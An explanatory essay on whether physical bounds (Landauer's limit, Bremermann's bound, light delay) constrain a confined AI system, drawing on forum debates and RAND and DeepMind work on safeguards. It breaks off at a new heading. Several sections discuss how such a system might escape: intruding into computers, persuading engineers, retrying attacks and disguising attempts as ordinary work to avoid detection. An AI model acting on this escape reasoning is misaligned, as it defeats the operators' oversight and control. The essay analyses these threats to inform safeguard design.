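# Why thermodynamic and speed-of-light bounds rarely bind a confined AI system

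## The three physical bounds and what it means for one to bind

Three physical bounds limit every computer, whatever its design, including one running a confined AI system. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat that erasing information must give off. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a given amount of energy, and therefore a given mass, can process information. No signal travels faster than light, so messages between distant machines are always delayed.

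Suppose a language model runs on a rack of chips in a data centre. Its operators restrict its computing power, the machines it can connect to and the people it can talk to. One engineer worries that the model might get past these restrictions. Another replies that physics limits what a rack of chips can do. This is true, but whether it answers the worry depends on how far the rack is from those limits and whether anything the model might try would bring it near them.

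The model in this example is a *confined system*, meaning an AI system whose operators restrict its computing power, connections and contacts. An *escape action* is anything such a system might do to get beyond those restrictions, mainly breaking into other computers or persuading people. Engineers count AI computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three-quarters of an English word.

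### Landauer's limit

The mathematician John von Neumann asked in 1948 lectures whether a computer at a given temperature must give off heat (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*). He suspected that every logical operation did. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025), the physicist Rolf Landauer corrected him in the early 1960s, saying that only operations that discard information have to give off heat. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, discards nothing, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. It discards information when it returns 0, because three different pairs of inputs give that output.

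The least heat for erasing one bit follows from the second law of thermodynamics in a few steps, which Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, set out as follows. A memory holds one bit, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. Its entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, so with two states the entropy is k ln 2. A reset then forces the memory into state 0. Only one state remains, and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. The memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it by absorbing heat. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T. Hence

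Q ≥ kT ln 2.

With k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and T = 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, one joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Nobody tested this for fifty years because no instrument could detect so little heat. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, instead computed the heat from the movements of a particle. Their memory was a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam jumped ten thousand times a second between two points 1.45 micrometres apart, so the bead behaved as if it sat in one of two wells with a barrier between them. The left well represented 0 and the right well represented 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters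 lowered the barrier over one second, from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, so that the bead could cross it. They then moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead to the right, and raised the barrier again. The bead ended up on the right wherever it had started. A camera recorded its position about 500 times a second, and the experimenters calculated the heat from this track and the known drag force.

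The experimenters typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. Slower erasure gave off less heat, and for drag times of tens of seconds the average levelled off at kT ln 2. The limit applies only to the average. Single runs sometimes fell below it, because a random kick from the water can carry the bead over the barrier without external work.

The bead ended in the right place at most about 95 per cent of the time, and *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) classes the work as a test under partial erasure. An erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum heat. If the reset succeeds with probability p, the minimum is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which at p = 0.8 is only 0.19 kT. At p = 0.5 it is zero, because the bit is as random as before and no information has been lost. In the 2015 account the measured heat also stayed above this lower minimum,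 and Bérut and colleagues mention two independent experiments that had since confirmed their result. Some philosophers of physics, including John Earman and John Norton, have questioned the principle itself. The measurements agree with it, but a test on one kind of memory cannot by itself settle an argument about a proof.

### Reversible computing, cold surroundings and fast erasure

A computer that erased nothing would not fall under Landauer's limit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps, meaning steps whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Because the gate keeps those two bits, it can run backwards and loses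 no information. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews a supporting experiment in which electric charge moved across a resistor without erasing any known information, and the heat released could be much less than kT ln 2.

Reversible computing saves less than this suggests, because every physical machine makes errors, and correcting an error requires erasing the record of what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd put the number of bits to erase at roughly t × ε × log(1/ε) for a computation of t steps with an error rate of ε per step. With one error in ten billion steps, this comes to about three bits per billion steps. The amount is tiny, but it grows with the length of the computation.

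Preparing blank memory also takes energy, which is easy to overlook. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes a machine that receives a memory of n zeros and reversibly copies n bits of data into it, releasing arbitrarily little heat. The machine appears to store the data without using energy, but energy was used outside the machine to prepare the blank memory. When the memory must be reused repeatedly and the accounting includes clearing it, the bound of kT ln 2 per bit applies again.

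Markov's (2014) review, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, describes reversible superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that give off less heat than Landauer's limit, but they apparently fail to scale to large sizes. Markov adds that wires and the amplifiers along them account for 30 to 60 per cent of the energy used in ordinary chips. These parts compute nothing irreversible, so reversible logic would not reduce their consumption.

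The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling the computer also lowers it. At 4 kelvin it is 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, 75 times lower than at 300 kelvin. On Earth, however, a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator working between 4 and 300 kelvin needs 74 joules of work for each joule it removes. Including that joule, the total energy used is 75 times the heat released at 4 kelvin, which exactly cancels the saving. Running the computer cold would save energy overall only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

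Faster erasure, by contrast, releases more heat. Infinitely slow erasure releases kT ln 2 per bit, and *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) confirms for a broad class of memories that the minimum extra heat is inversely proportional to the time allowed. In the bead experiment, Bérut and colleagues fitted the heat as kT ln 2 + B/τ, where τ is the drag time in seconds and B is 8.15 kT seconds. This gives 2.3 kT at 5 seconds, more than three times the limit, and 0.9 kT at 40 seconds. This value of B applies to a bead in water, not to a transistor, which is far smaller and faster.

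According to *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022), earlier versions of the 1/τ rule increasingly underestimate the heat released as erasure gets faster and more wasteful. In real memory chips the pattern can reverse. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements in which heat rose in proportion to the duration of the operation. A circuit that draws current throughout the operation would behave this way. In both cases, a ceiling computed from kT ln 2 overstates what a fast, ordinary irreversible computer could achieve.

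### Bremermann's bound and the ultimate laptop

Landauer's limit concerns heat and does not limit how fast a machine could run if it erased nothing. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, proposed that matter can process at most c²/h bits per second per kilogram, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. In quantum mechanics, an energy E corresponds to a frequency E/h, and Bremermann's bound treats this frequency as the greatest rate at which the energy could carry bits. Dividing the energy of a kilogram by h gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

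Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the quantum relation between energy and time. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later derived a similar bound more rigorously. A system whose average energy is E above its minimum needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a state that can be reliably distinguished from the old one by measurement. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. For a kilogram converted entirely into energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

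Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, imagines a computer at this bound, an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. To reach 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, it has to use all its mass-energy for computation, which leaves no solid matter. Its memory is radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would make errors and have to expel them as heat. Even at one error in ten billion operations, this would require a power of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the sun.

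An ordinary laptop falls so far short because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing, and because it uses billions of electrons to hold a single bit. For a kilogram of matter that is not converted to energy, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's estimate drops to about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, more than ten billion times lower than his extreme figure. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* tightens the extreme figure too, with bounds about a thousand times stricter than Lloyd's for parallel computation and about a billion times stricter for serial computation, in which each step starts only after the previous one finishes.

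The Margolus–Levitin bound is still far from binding if we count only the energy that goes into switching and leave out energy the chip cannot use. Reilly and Lloyd give about 10⁻¹⁶ joules for one operation of a modern transistor, and with that energy the bound allows a flip in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. A 5-gigahertz processor has a clock cycle of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, over a hundred million times longer.

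### Light delay

Light travels 299,792 kilometres per second in a vacuum, or 3.3 microseconds per kilometre. Glass slows it by about a third, so a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. The one-way delay in fibre is 30 milliseconds over 6,000 kilometres, roughly the width of the Atlantic, and 100 milliseconds halfway round the Earth. Real connections take longer because cables make detours and the equipment along the route adds delay. Better engineering can shorten the detours and recover some of the difference between glass and vacuum, but it cannot reduce the delay below 3.3 microseconds per kilometre.

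The same delay matters inside a computer. During one clock cycle at 5 gigahertz, light travels 6 centimetres, not much more than the size of a chip. Electrical signals in thin wires are slower than light, and Markov points out that one clock cycle is now far too short for a signal to cross the whole chip. Chip designers routinely have to plan around this delay, but not around Bremermann's bound. In Lloyd's ultimate laptop, a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip, so almost all the work has to happen in parallel.

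### How far present chips are from the floor

Comparing an AI chip with Landauer's limit requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make a simple estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note from the research organisation Forethought. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and they round the total to 10. Since a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, the limit for irreversible computing is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They put the chips of February 2025 at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the limit is about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

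Davidson and colleagues call the note rough, and both the chip efficiency and the number of bits erased per FLOP could change. Newer chips will do better than 10¹³ FLOP per joule, but a chip ten times as efficient would still be 300,000 times below the ceiling. The number of erasures is less certain. If a FLOP on irreversible hardware had to erase 1,000 bits instead of 10, the ceiling would drop to 3 × 10¹⁷ and the gap to a factor of about 30,000. Davidson and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch that the current kind of chip could become another 200 times more efficient. It would then reach 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, still 15,000 times below their ceiling. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so something better than today's chips is clearly possible.

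Published estimates of the distance to Landauer's limit differ by a factor of a million, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Energy as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues (2012) | One logic operation in a silicon circuit | About 1,000 |
| Reilly and Lloyd (2025) | One irreversible operation of a 5-nanometre transistor | About 35,000, from 10⁻¹⁶ joules |
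| Davidson and colleagues (2025) | One FLOP, against an ideal of 10 erasures | About 3 million |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) | "Modern world computers", operation unspecified | About a billion |

The two middle figures are consistent. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a FLOP uses 10⁻¹³ joules, as much as 1,000 transistor operations at 10⁻¹⁶ joules each. The ideal FLOP needs only 10 erasures, which accounts for the extra factor of 100. Part of the surplus energy goes to moving data, which, according to Markov, already took more energy than computing did in 2014. The figure of a billion is too high for this purpose, because it implies 3 × 10⁻¹² joules, about thirty times the energy of an entire FLOP on an AI chip. The figure of 1,000 came with a prediction that silicon would reach the limit within a couple of decades, but the 2025 transistor figure shows no sign of that.

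Suppose the rack in the data centre weighs a tonne and draws 100 kilowatts. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, it performs at most 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At Forethought's ceiling, it could perform 3 × 10²⁴ with the same power. Bremermann's bound for a tonne of matter is 1.4 × 10⁵³ bits per second. If each FLOP handles about 10 bits, the rack processes at most 10¹⁹ bits per second, which is 34 orders of magnitude below that bound.

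### Binding and slack, tight and loose

A large gap does not by itself show that a limit is irrelevant. A more useful test comes from optimisation, where a constraint *binds* if relaxing it would allow a better result and is *slack* otherwise. A limit therefore binds a confined system if relaxing it would let the system do more of what it is trying to do.

Suppose a model needs 10¹² FLOP per token and runs on chips that deliver 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Each token then takes 0.1 joules. (Real systems use more, because chips seldom run at their peak.) The system has an hour to finish a task that takes 10 million tokens, or a million joules, and its operators cap its power at 100 watts. In that hour it gets 360,000 joules and produces 3.6 million tokens. At 200 watts it would produce 7.2 million. The cap binds because each extra watt lets the system complete more of the task in the hour. At about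 278 watts it finishes just in time, and above that the cap is slack with respect to the deadline. A cap like this, which people choose and can change, is an *imposed limit*.

Landauer's limit does not bind at any of these power levels. The task's *thermodynamic floor* is the energy it would use if each erasure took only kT ln 2. That is 10¹⁹ FLOP times 10 erasures per FLOP times 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, or about 0.3 joules. If erasing bits took no energy at all, the chips would still use 0.1 joules per token, because their consumption comes from the way people build transistors and wires. The system would therefore write the same number of tokens.

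Markov draws a related distinction between tight limits, which real technology comes close to, and loose limits, which lie so far away that something else stops progress first. His clearest examples of loose limits are the bounds on speed. Calculations that extend the work of Bremermann and others, Lloyd's among them, would let the steady growth in computing power known as Moore's law continue for 150 or even 600 years, while the semiconductor industry's forecasts at the time gave it 10 to 20. Markov writes that such limits "are hopelessly loose and can be ignored". Cooling was the binding constraint that halted the rise in processor speeds. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it produced so much heat in a small area that it needed awkward cooling. That heat was many thousands of times Landauer's limit.

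Some limits are also weaker than they look. The textbook formula for the smallest spot a lens can focus implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot print features much below 70 nanometres. Manufacturers nevertheless used this light for chip generations from 45 nanometres down to 14, by distorting the printing masks so that the blurred image came out right. The formula was correct for a simpler way of printing than the one engineers went on to use. Reversible computing could similarly get around Landauer's limit, but nobody has yet made it work at scale.

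Markov considers the limit set by light delay one of the few physical limits that are reasonably tight. The argument, due to the computer scientist David Fisher, bounds how much a computation can be sped up by spreading it over many processors. The number of processors a signal can reach in t time steps grows as t² if they lie on a flat surface and as t³ if they fill a volume. Each performs at most t steps in that time, so their total work grows no faster than t³ on a surface or t⁴ in a volume. Leaving constant factors aside, a computation of 10¹² steps therefore needs at least 10,000 time steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, however many processors one adds. Chip designers run into this kind of limit in practice, because much of the delay in a modern circuit comes from its wires.

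Even a tight limit may not bind for a particular job. A thirty-millisecond delay across the Atlantic may decide which of two trading firms gets an order, but it makes no difference to someone waiting for a reply to an email. A loose limit rarely matters, because heat, money or the supply of chips stops a machine long before it reaches that limit. The exceptions are jobs too large for any physically possible hardware to finish, and the standard example is code-breaking by exhaustive search.

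## The view that the bounds are too loose to matter

Some people accept figures like Lloyd's as true but consider them useless for predicting what a real system will be able to do, because the bounds lie far above anything the system needs. A related argument is that physics cannot forbid breaking into computers or talking past guards, since people and machines have already done these things.

### The "vacuous bounds" exchange

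In July 2022, Noosphere89, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, posted *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a review of old predictions about superhuman AI. One was the intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and becomes far more intelligent within weeks or even hours. Noosphere89 argued that Landauer's limit makes this impossible on ordinary computers, because an AI would need more energy to become that much more intelligent, and acquiring it takes years of physical work.

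A critic replied in the comments that Landauer's limit proves this only if one also accepts "a pile of assumptions a mile high". The critic was probably the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, because another participant credits "gwern" with relevant points and the reasoning resembles an essay by Gwern on computational complexity.

Several of the assumptions in Noosphere89's argument do not follow from physics. Noosphere89 acknowledges assuming that practical reversible computers will stay out of reach. The argument also assumes that more intelligence requires more computation at the rate seen in today's training methods, and that an AI can't get energy quickly. Other commenters objected to the assumption about training because the known scaling laws describe one family of methods, and an AI might improve itself by finding a better one.

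The critic then mocked this style of argument for yielding only "vacuous bounds". The critic multiplied Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram by the Earth's mass, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and gave the answer as 3 × 10⁶⁵. The best supercomputers of the time reached about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If progress could go only another 20 orders of magnitude, the critic asked, "What, exactly, would it be unable to do" with ten orders of magnitude more or less? A footnote then admitted that the correct product is 3 × 10⁷⁵ and that the error was deliberate, to show readers who missed it how little the argument depended on the number.

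The operations Lloyd counts are smaller than a supercomputer's FLOP, but treating each FLOP as a thousand of them only narrows the gap from 57 orders of magnitude to 54, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Noosphere89's better reply was that the post concerned irreversible computers, for which Landauer's limit is far stricter than Lloyd's bound. Noosphere89 put the difference at roughly 35 orders of magnitude, but it depends on how much power the machine draws. At 100 watts, a one-kilogram computer could erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits per second, about 28 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. Either way the reply is correct, and it removes most of the headroom the critic pointed to. The remaining gap between present AI chips and Forethought's ceiling for irreversible computing is a factor of about three million, which is still large but no longer absurdly so.

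But a confined system can use very little of that room. Someone would have to design and manufacture better chips and install them in the rack, which the system cannot do from inside. Until it gets out, it can improve only by making better use of the chips it has. The critic's "plenty of room at the top" is therefore a stronger point about the future of AI in general than about one rack. Noosphere89's firebreak has a similar weakness here, because it would slow a system only if the system had to become vastly more intelligent before it could escape.

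Even a very loose bound can matter when the work a problem requires grows exponentially. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys that an exhaustive search must try, so ten orders of magnitude more computing lets the search handle a key only 33 bits longer. All 57 orders of magnitude allow only 189 more bits. Breaking into a computer or persuading someone rarely requires this kind of search unless a defender has blocked every other method.

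### How far brains are from what physics allows

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more concretely that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, and possibly millions or billions of times faster. Such minds could also copy themselves, share experiences and go without sleep.

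They get the lower figure by comparing switching speeds. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, performed one after another. A transistor that switches a billion times per second can complete a million such sequences per second, 10,000 times the neuron's hundred spikes.

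Yudkowsky and Soares count a thousand operations only for the information that a spike carries, not for the work of deciding whether to fire. They do not claim that a thousand operations would simulate a neuron down to its chemistry. They know of no consensus on how much computation the decision to fire takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence, because brains do most of their work in parallel.

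Their estimate also covers only speed. A machine that did the brain's work 10,000 times faster with the same energy efficiency would need 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, or 200 kilowatts. That is physically possible, but it is twice what the rack in the data centre draws, and the power supply could not provide it.

There is a separate dispute about how efficient the brain is. Yudkowsky has claimed that its computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature, because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again. Jacob Cannell quotes this claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and says that Yudkowsky misunderstands Landauer's limit. He argues that a synapse performs something like an analogue multiplication, which needs orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch, and that most of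 the brain's energy goes to communication between its parts. The title of one reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, states the opposite position.

A calculation in aleph.se's *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives Cannell's side some support. Dividing 20 watts by Landauer's limit yields at most 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second, only a few orders of magnitude above many estimates of the brain's rate. The calculation uses a limit of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is less than half the correct value at body temperature. The correct value, 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, lowers the maximum to about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second, slightly closer to those estimates.

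This dispute matters less for a confined system than one might expect. If Cannell is right that nothing can think much more efficiently than a brain, a human-level mind needs about 20 watts, and 100 kilowatts could run 5,000 of them on hardware as efficient as the brain. Humans can already break into computers and persuade guards, so the possibility of an escape does not depend on Yudkowsky's figure of half a million.

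### The parallel argument about computational complexity

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* deals with a different kind of limit, from complexity theory, which studies how steeply the work of solving a problem rises as the problem gets bigger. A computer can sort almost any list in reasonable time. But in the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, the worst-case time for every known general method rises very steeply as cities are added.

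Some writers, including the technologist Ramez Naam, have concluded that AI will face the same limits as people and so will never be much better than them at anything important. As Gwern reconstructs their argument, most important tasks get explosively harder as they get larger, so anyone can solve only small instances. Even the best possible agent would solve only slightly larger instances, gain slightly larger rewards, and have little effect on the world in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise doubtful or false.

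Tasks that are explosively hard in the worst case are usually easier in practice, so worst-case results don't show that important tasks are explosively hard. In the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, programmers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors by design, so one machine can run thousands of times faster than another even if their running times grow at the same rate as the problem gets larger.

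Gwern also objects to the idea that small advantages bring small rewards. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated about 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game against him. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it wins 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

The part of the essay most relevant to confinement is about computer security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency got into a wide range of systems without theoretical breakthroughs or exotic computers. It seldom had to solve the hard mathematical problems that ciphers rely on, because it could get what it wanted in other ways. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of those problems is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

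Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, takes the opposite side. He thinks fears about superintelligence rest on an undefined word and that complexity theory is a firmer basis for judging what AI can do. He has a point about definitions. Hardness is also a useful rule of thumb, because it is reasonable to expect trouble with a problem when the running time of every known method grows explosively with the problem's size. But a theorem about how hard it is to find the shortest route doesn't establish whether a delivery company can find a good one, and an intruder likewise needs only one way in that works.

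Gwern concludes that complexity classes "do not tightly bind outcomes" and show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. The essay is less convincing about confined AI. Gwern concedes that an argument from fixed resources might apply to an AI permanently confined to one computer, but then asks "how intelligent could such an AI possibly be if it can't get out?" Here Gwern assumes that any sufficiently intelligent system can get out, but whether intelligence is enough to escape a well-built enclosure is the point in dispute.

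### What a list of limits leaves undecided

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a more guarded version of the same view in *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, later revised), a report on how AI might develop from human level to superintelligence. They define superintelligence roughly as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They call such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and include a table of what would still limit it.

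The table lists the speed of light, Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound under fundamental physics. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For a kilogram of matter inside a sphere ten centimetres in radius, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. A one-kilogram, 30-terabyte drive holds 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, 28 orders of magnitude fewer, so this bound is as loose as Bremermann's.

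In the caption, Genewein and colleagues write that these limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. They neither promise these feats nor rule them out, and elsewhere in the report they warn against assuming that a superintelligence could certainly reshape matter with nanobots or upload human brains. On this reading, a loose bound is a reason for uncertainty, and it is also a mistake to take it as evidence that a system can do anything.

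Other entries in their table seem more likely to constrain a confined system than the physical bounds. Experiments on people and societies run in real time unless a computer can simulate them accurately enough. Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement limit what anyone can predict or control. A system trying to persuade an engineer who reads messages twice a day has to wait for replies, however fast it thinks, and it may know very little about the engineer.

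### The argument from what has already been done

People have broken into computer systems and persuaded others many times, so physics allows both. This is the strongest argument for the view that the bounds are too loose to matter. It doesn't extend to curing ageing, which nobody has done and which physics may or may not allow.

1. A limit stops an action only if the action needs more than the limit allows.
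2. Whatever a person or an existing machine has already done lies within the limits.
3. People and machines have already intruded into computer systems and persuaded guards.
4. So physics does not forbid actions of that kind.

The claim that a limit stops only what exceeds it seems right, provided we count everything the action needs, including failed attempts. Suppose each try takes one joule and one try in 10³⁰ succeeds. A single try takes little energy, but a success takes 10³⁰ joules on average, about forty minutes of the sun's entire output. The claim also doesn't address limits that slow an action without stopping it, as light delay does to a conversation across the Atlantic.

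Anything people have already done must be possible under the laws of nature, but a given rack may not be able to repeat it. The National Security Agency had large computers, a large staff and years to work, while a confined system has only what its operators allow. Energy is unlikely to be the obstacle. A human brain running at 20 watts uses 52 megajoules in a month, and the 100-kilowatt rack draws that much in under nine minutes. Even if chips needed a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same work, the rack would draw enough for a month of the brain's work in six days. The lack of a network connection could be much harder to overcome.

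The historical claim is true, but the examples differ from an escape in ways that matter. Genewein and colleagues cite work reported by OpenAI in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This is impressive evidence that machines can find flaws on their own, but Linux's source code is public, and a confined system may be unable to read the software that holds it. Prisoners have talked guards into helping them, but they could often get to know those guards in person over a long time.

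The conclusion is sound as long as "of that kind" is read narrowly. Past intrusions prove that intrusion is possible, but not that it would succeed against a particular defence. One success after a thousand failures would prove the possibility equally well. Operators need to know how often attempts succeed and how many the system will get. If a defence stops 999 attempts in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding with one attempt and about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once with a thousand.

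A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI*, another LessWrong post that denies complexity theory any practical role, makes a similar point. Some people doubt that even a superintelligence could carry out a difficult plan on its first try. The commenter thinks this is the wrong constraint, because a system will normally get more tries unless someone has already contained it so well that it has only one. In that case, the commenter adds, containment has mostly succeeded.

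Defences can also improve after an intrusion. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use much more AI as it gets cheaper, so a method that worked last year may meet a different defence this year. The argument remains just as valid because the physics has not changed, but it becomes less useful in practice.

Precedent is least useful for judging defences that nobody is known to have broken. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, its author expects that some ciphers would resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this matters, because such a system might take the owner and the computer apart atom by atom. Nobody has done that, so past achievements cannot show that it is possible. There is much better precedent for getting round a cipher by ordinary means, as the National Security Agency did. When no breach is known, the defence may be strong, no capable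 attacker may have tried, or a breach may have gone unnoticed. To find out whether physics rules out a breach, someone has to calculate the minimum resources any attack would need and compare them with the bound.

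## The view that physical law can anchor safeguards

A physical limit that doesn't constrain an attacker today could do so later, because defenders partly control what an attacker must do. For example, if the only way into a computer is to guess a long random key, no physically possible computer could finish the search. Some researchers therefore propose building defences on limits that hold for every attacker, however intelligent.

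### RAND's hypothesis

In 2025, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, applied this idea to superintelligent AI. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards even against a system far more intelligent than themselves. They are arguing against the fatalism they find in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, the view that no available tool could reliably stop such a system. Both sides accept that physical limits exist, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the book's supplement.

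Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw three kinds of limits from earlier RAND work on what even a superintelligence could not overcome. Computational complexity means some problems would take any computer too long to solve. Information theory limits what anyone can learn from a message. The physical world is also hard to manipulate, since a program can't move an object without a machine or a person.

Some of these limits are stricter than Landauer's or Bremermann's. If an intercepted message contains no information about a secret, nobody can learn the secret from it, however much computing power they have.

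Vermeer and Heitzenrater turn limits into defences using four components that security engineers already work with. Suppose the rack in the data centre will loosen its restrictions only when it receives an order with a valid digital signature. The *primitive* is the basic building block, here the mathematical problem that makes a signature hard to forge without the secret key. The *protocol* is the set of rules for combining these blocks, such as who signs an order and how the rack checks it. *Practices* keep the protocol usable for people, because if signing takes an hour, someone will leave the key plugged in. The *threat model* describes exactly what the attacker can do, for instance control every program on the rack but not open the safe that holds the key.

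The threat model matters most when the attacker is an AI of unknown ability. A signature scheme may be excellent against an attacker who can't open the safe holding the signing key, but the same mathematics provides very little protection if the attacker can get an employee to open the safe.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the method with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI adversary called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan's assumed powers grow in steps, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a defense at each one. They first move their keys offline. They then put up Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, in case AIvan can pick up stray signals from their equipment. Next they adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Their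 last resort is a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message, which they use once and then destroy.

The order makes sense because the last step, the one-time pad, relies on a different kind of limit from the step before it, post-quantum ciphers. Those ciphers depend on problems that mathematicians believe to be hard, but nobody has proved that no fast method of breaking them exists, and theorems about worst cases don't fill this gap. The one-time pad doesn't depend on such a belief, because every message of the same length fits the encrypted text equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not pick out the right one.

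But the pad protects the message only in transit. Alice has to write the message and Bob has to read it, and both must store the pad somewhere until they use it. New physics would not help AIvan with the mathematics, but it might help it look inside Bob's safe. One-time pads also failed in practice during the Second World War, as *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes.

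The example also differs from confinement because AIvan is an eavesdropper, so Alice and Bob can leave it out of their conversation. A confined language model is part of the conversation, because its operators run it to get answers. Encryption can protect the keys and passwords that would let the model out, but it can't protect the engineer who reads the model's answers.

### Cost, delay and detection

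Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe the aim of their safeguards as "not invulnerability, but deliberate cost imposition". Each layer makes an attacker use more time, computation or energy, and gives defenders more chances to notice and respond. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs formal work and testing. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on the work of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, likewise leaves open what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

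Detection may be the most valuable of these effects. Suppose again that a defence stops 999 attempts in 1,000, and that the operators notice one failed attempt in twenty and shut the system down permanently the first time they do. The chance that the system gets out before they notice is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 2 per cent. If they notice only one failure in a thousand, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Much therefore depends on whether a capable system can make its attempts look like ordinary work, which physical law does little to prevent.

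A delay also helps only if someone uses it. A barrier that holds for a week is useless if nobody checks the logs for a month.

### Provably safe systems

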